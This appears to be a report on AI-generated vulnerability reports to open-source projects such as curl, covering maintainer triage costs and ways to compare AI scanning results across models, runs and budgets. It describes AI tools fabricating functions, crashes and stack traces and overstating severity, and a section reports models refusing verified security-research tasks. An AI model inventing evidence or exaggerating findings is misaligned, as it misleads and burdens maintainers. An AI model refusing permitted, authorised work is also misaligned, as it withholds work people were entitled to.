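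## The cost of wrong and trivial reports to open-source maintainers

Reports that get past these filters go to a project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have to read a report to find out whether it was worth reading. Curl has the best public record of this burden, because its maintainers publish even the wrong reports and Stenberg writes about them nearly every week.

### From invented flaws to real ones

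Curl opened a bug bounty in 2019 and by July 2025 had paid over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning model output that nobody had checked. Only about 5% had turned out to be vulnerabilities, a much smaller share than in earlier years. Most of the rest were also wrong or harmless, and the maintainers often suspected AI was involved in those too but couldn't be sure.

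In an October 2026 talk, Stenberg analyzed one slop report. The function cited as the cause of the crash did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger output of the crash was made up.

By the end of 2025, curl's best reports also relied on AI. According to *Daniel's week, December 13, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), the project received six reports in one December week. Two were plainly slop and one was real. AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Two weeks later nine more reports arrived, and the maintainers confirmed one. AISLE quotes its co-founder Fort as saying that mass use of AI lowered the quality of the median report and raised that of the best ones. AISLE has an interest in this comparison because several of the best reports were its own, but the December reports fit the comparison well.

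The maintainers ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and, at the same time, moved from HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Fewer reports came in, but Stenberg (2026, *Daniel's week, February 12, 2026*) noted that slop had already reached the new inbox. Since both changes happened at once, the drop doesn't show how much the money had mattered. GitHub's reporting system also suited the project poorly. For instance, the maintainers couldn't publish invalid reports or label the slop to keep statistics on it. The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

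Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* on 22 April that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Among the rest, a larger share than before identified a real bug that was not a vulnerability. By 26 May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

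When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty may have helped a little by driving away people who were guessing for money, but it can't explain why other projects saw the same improvement, or why more people than ever sent reports after the bounty ended. In July 2025, Stenberg had doubted that ending the bounty would stop the bad reports, because many of the people sending them believed they were helping.

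The share of good reports roughly tripled, but the maintainers' work still grew. Suppose curl's maintainers had to read 100 reports over some period of 2025 and 200 over an equally long period of 2026. At confirmation rates of 5% and 15%, the number of vulnerabilities rises from 5 to 30, and the number of reports that aren't vulnerabilities rises from 95 to 170.

### Hours per report

In July 2025, three or four of the seven people on curl's security team worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours per report. Eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote, which at those rates would take between 12 and 96 person-hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but most of the others don't, and some may have only three hours a week for it, all of which a single bad report can use up.

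Better reports take maintainers longer to assess. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist by searching the code, but has to work through a plausible one. The fix is usually quick, but Stenberg said in his October talk that each issue takes hours to days, nearly all of it spent understanding the claim and deciding whether it is a vulnerability.

A confirmed vulnerability brings more work. Somebody has to find out which version introduced it, write an advisory, and discuss the details with the person who reported it and the rest of the team. In May 2026 this work filled almost all of Stenberg's working days, and Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about the hours for the first time.

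The October talk also quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000 in labour (roughly $72 an hour), about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, but it is the low end of what curl's maintainers reported. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high would still cost about $36,000.

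Some of the work falls on people outside the project. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, so security teams around the world have to check whether each new CVE affects them and install the update. Curl's maintainers try not to issue a CVE for a flaw that would never hurt anyone, partly to spare those teams the effort.

### Forty-five reports from one scanner

In October 2026, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. It uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published on 18 November, Stenberg reviewed 45 vulnerabilities that the service had reported in curl.

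| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | False, if only vulnerabilities count | False, if any real bug counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong in substance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 40 (89%) | 4 (9%) |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 89% were false if a report had to describe a vulnerability, and 9% were false if it only had to point to something that needed fixing, as 41 did. The 89% figure measures how accurate the scanner's claims were, because it presented all 45 as vulnerabilities. The 9% figure is closer to how useful the reports were to the project.

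The choice of measure also determines whether OSS Scanner's reports were better or worse than the average report to curl. In 2026, about 43% of all reports to the project described ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. If the maintainers confirmed about 15% of the year's reports as vulnerabilities, as they did in April, then roughly 42% were neither. The looser measure counts only those as false, and by it OSS Scanner did much better, with 9% false reports against 42%. The stricter measure also counts ordinary bugs as false, and by it OSS Scanner did slightly worse, with 89% against 85%. The second difference could easily be chance, since a 15% rate would give about seven vulnerabilities in 45 reports and OSS Scanner found five.

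Two earlier batches had the same weakness. In May, a Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the other maintainers spent several hours checking them and found that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The scan also listed about twenty problems as ordinary bugs, and hardly any of those were false alarms. The model was evidently good at finding mistakes in the code but much worse at identifying which ones mattered for security.

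The other batch came from a security engineer at Trail of Bits, who spent a week in June working on curl in a project with OpenAI. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the maintainers treated one as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*). The others were ordinary bugs, a few false alarms, and places where the documentation needed to be clearer. The documentation problems don't fit neatly into either measure, because the code worked as intended but the report still led to an improvement.

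Even curl's maintainers sometimes change their minds about whether a bug is a vulnerability. On one Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided it was "just a bug" (*Daniel's week, April 18, 2026*, Stenberg, 2026). In a batch with only five confirmed vulnerabilities, a few decisions like this could change the strict rate noticeably.

Reporters may also dispute the maintainers' decision. In December 2025 the maintainers of curl fixed a mistake in how it checks certificates, but decided it was too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. MITRE contacted curl about the decision in February, May and June 2026, and agreed with it on 24 June, more than six months after the bug was fixed.

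Neither percentage reflects how serious a flaw is. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a memory flaw in curl that the maintainers rated high severity. They had given only two other published flaws that rating since 2021, and they moved the next release forward by two weeks to fix this one. Such a find could matter more to curl's users than dozens of minor ones, but it would count as one confirmed report.

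### What a false-report rate leaves out

Reports can cost maintainers time in several ways, and a false-report rate captures only some of them:

| What takes the time | Does a false-report rate count it? |
|---|---|
| The flaw is invented | Yes |
| The flaw is an ordinary bug | Only if the count is limited to vulnerabilities |
| Someone has already reported it | Usually not, because the report is valid |
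| The report is far too long | No |
| It comes without a fix or a way to reproduce the flaw | No |
| There are too many valid reports | No |

Duplicates have become more common because many people run similar tools on the same code. Curl now receives duplicates so detailed that Stenberg doubts people could have written them without AI. In a guide for reporters, he warns that the maintainers may have seen the same flaw seven times already. A duplicate should take less work than the first report, but someone still has to recognise it as a duplicate.

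Most reports are also much longer than they need to be. Stenberg (2025) mentions one of 736 lines in *Daniel's week, December 27, 2025*. According to the guide, reports should begin with a short paragraph, written by the reporters themselves, that describes the problem and the harm it can do. This saves the maintainers time and tests whether the reporter understands the flaw well enough to report it.

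Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026* that very few reporters ever contribute a fix or help with the repair. Reports may also lack a reproducer, a small program that demonstrates the flaw. Maintainers need one to check the claim and test their fix, so if the reporter leaves it out, they have to write it themselves. Stenberg considers a patch valuable even if it gets only 80% of the way to the goal.

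A report may also identify a real flaw but get much else wrong. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the GNOME desktop for Linux, describes AI-written reports that exaggerate the danger or make irrelevant claims. Some contain fake stack traces, which are supposed to record what a program was doing when it crashed. An evaluator would normally count such a report as correct if the flaw is real, but a maintainer may still lose hours trying to understand a crash that never happened.

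Stenberg also complains about reports of real flaws that have almost no practical effect. These flaws need an unlikely combination of options or cause failures so obvious that any developer would notice. Curl's maintainers considered rejecting all low-severity flaws but decided they couldn't, because a reporter can appeal through the CVE program, and someone else will then assign a CVE number if the flaw is a true vulnerability.

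The burden of volume is the hardest to measure this way, because it would remain even if every report were correct. By late May 2026, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, and two and a half weeks later it had eighteen. A team that sent only real, new, well-written reports could still overwhelm curl's maintainers, despite having a false-report rate of zero.

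### Other projects

Other projects have had experiences like curl's. In April 2026, Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were seeing more and better reports. People from 27 projects said they were, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and it probably attracted people who were already struggling. It also gives no figures for individual projects, so it doesn't show whether the kernel's reports have grown as fast as curl's.

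*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that AI slop hits large projects hardest, and that their maintainers name burnout as their top concern. This conflicts somewhat with Stenberg's view that slop is no longer a problem at curl. Respondents may use "slop" for any unwelcome AI contribution, including code, or curl may be attracting more skilled reporters than most projects do.

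Catanzaro saw much the same change at GNOME as Stenberg did. Most AI-written vulnerability reports were slop for most of 2025, but by October 2026 most were pretty good. Scans of individual GNOME projects have found around 100 security bugs, enough to keep a few volunteers busy for a long time even if all the reports were accurate.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software, paused payouts in spring 2026. Stenberg thinks the growing number of reports contributed to that decision, which came about two months after curl's own.

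GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of the checking before maintainers saw any reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot with Microsoft's MDASH system that narrowed thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. These went privately to six open-source projects, an average of 16.5 per project. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings reached a maintainer.

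Some of the other 95% or more may have been duplicates, or real bugs too minor to pass on, so the pilot doesn't give a false-positive rate for MDASH. It does show how much work maintainers would face if someone forwarded the output of such a system without checking it. Curl faced something similar in 2025, when the security company ZeroPath gave the project a list of more than 600 potential issues. The 16 checked reports are probably more useful to a project with three volunteers, but a project with enough staff may still prefer to get unchecked reports early, as some maintainers did when they asked Anthropic for them.

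### Pausing and publishing

In July 2026 curl temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) announced the break two weeks ahead in *curl summer of bliss* and promised full service only to customers with paid support contracts. When someone sent a report to Stenberg's private address anyway, Stenberg ignored it.

*What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed new features that had been waiting, worked on neglected parts of the code, and filled gaps in the documentation. Delays to such work are a cost of triage that doesn't appear in any count of hours per report, because nobody records the improvements that a busy maintainer didn't make.

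The pause caused no obvious problems. No emergency required a CVE number, and no company bought a support contract to get around the pause, which Stenberg took as a sign that curl's commercial users weren't worried. They may also not have noticed the pause. When reporting resumed in August, Stenberg expected a backlog with many duplicates and said it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained anything. The pause gave the maintainers a rest, but it didn't reduce the flow of reports for long. In October, Stenberg described all the key maintainers as overloaded and close to their limits.

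Curl's next step, on 26 October, was to start handling less serious flaws in public. Stenberg says the change is entirely a response to the number of reports. In recent years the maintainers could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions were below high severity, so nearly everything now goes to the open issue tracker. Each report takes as much work as before, but the hope is that more people will share that work by helping to judge the claim, checking that the fix is complete, or looking for similar mistakes nearby before the release instead of after.

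Publishing a flaw before the fixed version is out gives attackers slightly more time to exploit it. Stenberg accepts this as a real disadvantage for users, and limits it by keeping high and critical flaws private. Others worried that a reporter might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it in public. Stenberg replies that reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity. Echo's comparison of severity ratings supports this for AI-written reports, since nearly all the mismatches were overstatements.

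### Whether reports still deserve special treatment

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, thinks the problem is more fundamental. Open-source maintainers are generally free to ignore requests from strangers. Valsorda used to teach new team members that vulnerability reports were an exception because the reporter gave the project a rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. In return, the maintainers owed the reporter a prompt answer and public credit.

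Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that neither a reporter's insight nor their silence is worth much now. Maintainers can get the insight by running a model themselves, and attackers can do the same, so a reporter's silence protects users less than it did. Deciding which findings are real is the scarce work, and a stranger can't help with it because maintainers have no reason to trust the stranger's judgement. Valsorda had recently argued that curl's pause went too far, but could no longer explain why answering reports was the best use of a maintainer's time.

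Part of this argument is that the share of useful reports in a security inbox is now about the same as in a model's own output. Curl's figures are roughly consistent with that. Its maintainers confirmed about 15% of outside reports as vulnerabilities in spring 2026, compared with 1 of 5 from the Mythos scan, 1 of 22 from Trail of Bits and 5 of 45 from OSS Scanner. However, these batches weren't raw model output, and the Trail of Bits list included issues that may not have been presented as vulnerabilities. A maintainer who ran a model without much filtering would probably get a smaller share of real vulnerabilities.

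The serious flaw from September is harder to reconcile with Valsorda's view. People had been running AI tools on curl for about a year, and the maintainers used several themselves, but the flaw went unreported until an Anthropic employee found it with the company's own scanner. Valsorda concedes that not everyone can run the best models yet, and expects openly available ones to catch up within one to three months. Even if that is right, a report that arrives a month before attackers can find the same flaw is worth keeping secret. Curl's policy suits this case better than a general rule would, because it drops secrecy only for minor flaws.

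Catanzaro worries more about maintainers who reject reports. Some GNOME projects prohibit AI-generated text in issue reports. Since nearly all vulnerability reports now contain such text, Catanzaro argues that the ban amounts to refusing all vulnerability reports, while attackers can still scan the code. Catanzaro wants GNOME to stop depending on projects that keep the ban.

Supporters of the ban usually reply that a person could read the AI's report, understand it and rewrite it. Catanzaro answers that rewriting 100 reports would take months, and that people who aren't obliged to report anything will go elsewhere or publish the flaws themselves. Stenberg wants reporters to communicate as humans, but asks for one human-written paragraph, not a complete rewrite. Catanzaro might write a quick summary too, but wouldn't expect it to be as useful as the full report. Their positions therefore differ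 little in practice, at least for reporters who have checked their findings.

None of them disputes that the flaws are worth fixing. Curl's four releases from April to October 2026 fixed 57 vulnerabilities, including the 22 in October that Stenberg announced a week ahead. These flaws were already in the code, so fixing them made users safer. Stenberg considers that a good part of the surge in reports, and he is also glad that almost none of the flaws are terrible.

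The curl project lacks people to do the work. Stenberg would like companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but doesn't expect many to start. In June, Stenberg thanked two new sponsors at the $1,000-a-month level. At the labour cost in Contrast Security's example, $1,000 pays for about 14 hours of triage, enough for roughly one difficult report.

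## Comparing results across models, budgets and repeated runs

Projects like curl receive vulnerability reports from many models and tools, and the companies behind them often announce how many vulnerabilities they have found. The model with the largest count isn't necessarily the best, because two equally able models can produce very different counts if one gets more attempts, more money, better tools, more information or easier software to search.

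### Same ability, different counts

In MobileCybench, Zhang and colleagues gave each model two attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if either attempt worked. By that measure, the models solved 30.8% of tasks (77 of 250), while 24.8% of individual attempts succeeded (124 of 500). Both figures are correct, but a company that publishes the first kind will look better than one that publishes the second.

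The effect of a larger budget is hard to separate from the effect of trying again. Yang and colleagues took ten AnonVul flaws that all six of their models had missed and raised the limits from 20 minutes and $5 per attempt to 60 minutes and $50. They also added two newer models. Only 8 of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, and five of those finished within the old limits, so those five successes probably came from trying again or from using a newer model.

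Tools can matter even more. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) compared five set-ups on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, using 64 flaws that its developers disclosed later. Two set-ups used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with different harnesses at their default settings. Anthropic's harness found 15 of the 64 flaws, and Visa's found 3.

The measured gap between two models can depend on the information they start with. In AnonVul, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 11.4% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 19.7% when they had only the running application. When they also had the source code, they succeeded in 25.0% and 26.5%, which narrowed the gap from 8.3 percentage points to 1.5.

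Scores also depend on which targets the testers choose. In HoF-Bench, the median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws over four passes but only 31% of the flaws in C, so a company could raise its score a lot by testing on web applications. The answer key matters too. Wu and colleagues first scored the wolfSSL scans against nine flaws from Anthropic's work with Mythos, and both Opus 4.8 set-ups scored zero. Both scored above zero only after the researchers extended the key to 64 flaws.

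### Twenty-four models on one codebase

Galea Curmi and Wilde made a much broader comparison in their October 2026 study, testing 24 combinations of model and harness on one production program, which they call Conduit. They searched it with DeepSec, an open-source scanner that first looks for suspicious patterns in the code to choose which files to investigate. In this case it chose about 150. A model then reads those files, reports flaws, and reviews its own reports in a separate session. The researchers told the models to read the code but not run it.

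They then merged reports with the same cause, had a model from a different family review anything new, and required a working proof of concept. They ran each combination twice. Together, the 48 runs found 265 distinct vulnerabilities and 511 ordinary bugs.

No combination came close to finding all 265 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 did best, finding 127 in one run and 115 in the other. The runs had 82 in common, so it found 160 in total (60.4%). Another 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model, though not always the same one. The other models may still be able to find these, because a flaw that many models each have a small chance of finding will often be found by just one of them.

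Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested four of the models with a minimal prompt and with DeepSec's detailed one, which lists common types of flaw and common causes of false alarms:

| Model | Vulnerabilities per run, minimal prompt | Vulnerabilities per run, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 |

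With the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found more than twice as many vulnerabilities as GLM-5.1, but with the detailed prompt it found only about 20% more. GLM-5.1 apparently stopped too early with the minimal prompt, since its average cost per run rose from $13 to $71 with the detailed one. The share of its reports that the researchers couldn't confirm also rose, from 13% to 28%. Composer-2.5 overtook GPT-5.5 by five vulnerabilities, but GPT-5.5's own two runs differed by nine, finding 91 and 82.

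The models ran in different harnesses, so the study doesn't rank them on equal terms. The Claude models used Claude Code, OpenAI's models used Codex, Composer and Grok used Cursor, and nearly all the others used a basic agent called mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 got the best result with the basic agent, and might have done better or worse with a more elaborate one.

Its control of contamination is good but incomplete. The flaws weren't public when the scans began, so the models couldn't have remembered advisories about them, but Conduit's source code is public and may well have been in their training data. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that the models may also have seen related defects, as could have happened with the FreeBSD flaw and the older Kerberos advisory. Outsiders can't check for such precedents because the researchers are withholding the program's real name while some of its flaws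 remain unfixed.

### Overlap between repeated runs

To compare two runs of the same model, Galea Curmi and Wilde use the Jaccard index:

overlap = flaws found in both runs / flaws found in at least one run

Suppose the first run finds flaws A, B, C and D, and the second finds C, D and E. They have two flaws in common out of five, so the overlap is 0.4. Identical runs would have an overlap of 1, and runs with nothing in common would have an overlap of 0. In the study, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.83:

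| Model | First run | Second run | In both | In at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 0.51 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 0.35 |

On average, a single run finds (1 + overlap)/2 of the flaws that the two runs find together, because adding the two counts includes the shared flaws twice. For these models, that share is between 68% and 91%.

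A model's findings can overlap heavily between runs even when it misses most of the flaws. Gemma-4-31B was the most consistent model but found only 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. Similarly, in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Gemini gave the most consistent results over three identical attempts, but Claude detected more flaws.

A model can also report a similar number of flaws in each scan while the flaws themselves differ widely. Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the small model gpt-5-mini. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 possible flaws. Together, the scans flagged 243 different places in the code, but only 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in just one. Nobody had confirmed these reports, so some of the variation may come from false alarms.

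In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for that explanation. They scanned ten small JavaScript programs five times with each of five Claude configurations, and used a conventional scanner's findings as the answer key. When a configuration found a flaw in the answer key, it usually did so in all five scans (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 reports that weren't in the answer key, 80 appeared only once.

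But the answer key came from a scanner sold by Snyk, the researchers' company, and it can omit real vulnerabilities. All 25 scans of one program reported a database flaw that the scanner had probably missed. In another program, all 25 scans reported a database flaw in a function that never contacts a database, so repetition doesn't prove that a report is correct. False alarms also don't explain all the variation, because the overlap figures for Conduit count only confirmed vulnerabilities and are still close to 0.5 for most models.

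### Why all the finds together are not the total

The 265 vulnerabilities are those that at least one of the 48 runs found. Conduit almost certainly contains more. Other parts of the same study confirmed 65 further findings that none of the 48 runs reported, though some of these may be ordinary bugs. All 24 combinations also used the same pattern search to choose files, so they could all have missed a flaw in a file that the search didn't select. GLM-5.3 therefore probably found less than 60.4% of Conduit's vulnerabilities. If Conduit had 400, for example, the 160 that GLM-5.3 found would be 40%.

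Tests with a known answer key show how much the combined findings of several models or runs can miss. In HoF-Bench, Simecek and colleagues gave ten models the right files and ran a total of 80 passes on each flaw, but the models still missed 10 of the 95 flaws. Even combined, the five set-ups that scanned wolfSSL missed 21 of the 64 flaws disclosed later. Four of those 21 were in assembly code and a header file that none of the set-ups could read.

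Wu and colleagues estimated statistically how many different reports this set-up could produce if it kept scanning Pillow. The estimate is based on how often each report recurs, since many one-off reports suggest that others have yet to appear. The estimated total was about 302, of which the ten scans had already produced about 80%.

The figure of 302 is an estimate of the reports the set-up could make, not of the vulnerabilities in Pillow, so coming close to it doesn't mean the scans found nearly all the vulnerabilities. People later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the version the researchers had scanned, and the ten scans had reported only four of them. The system's pattern rules had excluded 16 of the 21 before any code reached the model, so running the same system again could not have found those 16.

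### The cost of a search

The OpenBSD search by Carlini and colleagues cost under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, or at most about $20 per run on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but that figure is misleading on its own because Anthropic also had to pay for the runs that missed the flaw.

If a run costs *c* and has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, the average cost of finding it is:

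expected cost = *c* / *p*

At $20 per run and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the expected cost of finding the flaw is $20,000. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single success. Even if the odds were one in a thousand, another thousand runs would have a 37% chance of missing the flaw. The runs also weren't identical, because Anthropic assigned them different files, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain bugs.

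Charging the full $20,000 to one flaw would overstate the cost of finding it, since the campaign also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost would be $500 each. A similar search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

Galea Curmi and Wilde report much lower costs, such as $0.87 per confirmed vulnerability for GLM-5.3 and $1.25 for GPT-5.5. These figures count a vulnerability twice if both runs found it. Counting each vulnerability once raises the cost to about $1.32 for GLM-5.3 and $1.95 for GPT-5.5. The figures also exclude the work of merging reports, reviewing them and testing the proofs.

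A more expensive model doesn't necessarily report more flaws. Given the same suspicious places in Pillow's code, gpt-5-mini reported an average of 134 flaws per scan for $161, while GPT-5.5 reported 127 for about $900. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $330 and reported only eight. Sonnet may have overlooked many real flaws or correctly rejected many false alarms, and we can't tell which from the cost per report.

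### Refusals and blocked runs

AI providers often block requests that could help attackers, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Yang and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra unranked after its 20 refusals on AnonVul, and reported blocked attempts separately from the 139 that ran. MobileCybench instead counts a blocked run as a failure unless the model has saved a working attack. Under that rule, Astra would have scored 0 out of 20, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made all 20 attempts and failed every one.

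In MobileCybench, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42 of the 99 runs that had a transcript (42.4%), and Opus 4.8 refused in 24 of 96 (25.0%), even though Anthropic had verified the researchers' account for security work. Zhang and colleagues found no refusals in the available transcripts of the other three models.

The refusals may have affected the ranking. Opus 5 succeeded in 26 of its 100 runs, while the top-ranked model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 29. Seven of Opus 5's successes came from the 42 runs with a refusal (17%), and 19 came from the other 58 (33%). If the runs with a refusal had succeeded as often as the others, Opus 5 would have had about 33 successes, more than Sol.

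This is a rough guess, because the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. The estimate would be too low if Anthropic's safeguards tend to intervene when the model is close to a working attack, and too high if they intervene more often on apps that are hard to attack. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate what the scores would have been without refusals.

A refusal is a failure for someone choosing a product, because the product didn't do the job. But if the goal is to measure what the underlying model can do, refusals make the score too low by an unknown amount. The type of account also matters, since Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary accounts to get more refusals than their verified ones.

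### Two claims side by side

The OpenBSD search and GLM-5.3's result on Conduit show what a reader needs to know before comparing two claims:

| | Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | GLM-5.3 on Conduit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An operating system known for its security | An unnamed production program |
| Attempts | About 1,000 runs on different files | 2 runs over about 150 files |
| Tools | Could run the program and use debuggers | Instructed only to read the code |
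| Result | One serious flaw and several dozen other findings | 160 vulnerabilities, confirmed with working proofs |
| Cost of the runs | Under $20,000 | About $210 |

GLM-5.3 found more flaws for about 1% of the money, but that is very weak evidence that it is the better model. Experts have reviewed OpenBSD for decades, so the flaws that remain are probably harder to find. Conduit may have had many flaws that nobody had ever looked for, and Mythos Preview might have found as many or more there for a similar price. The study also rated 169 of the 265 flaws medium in severity.
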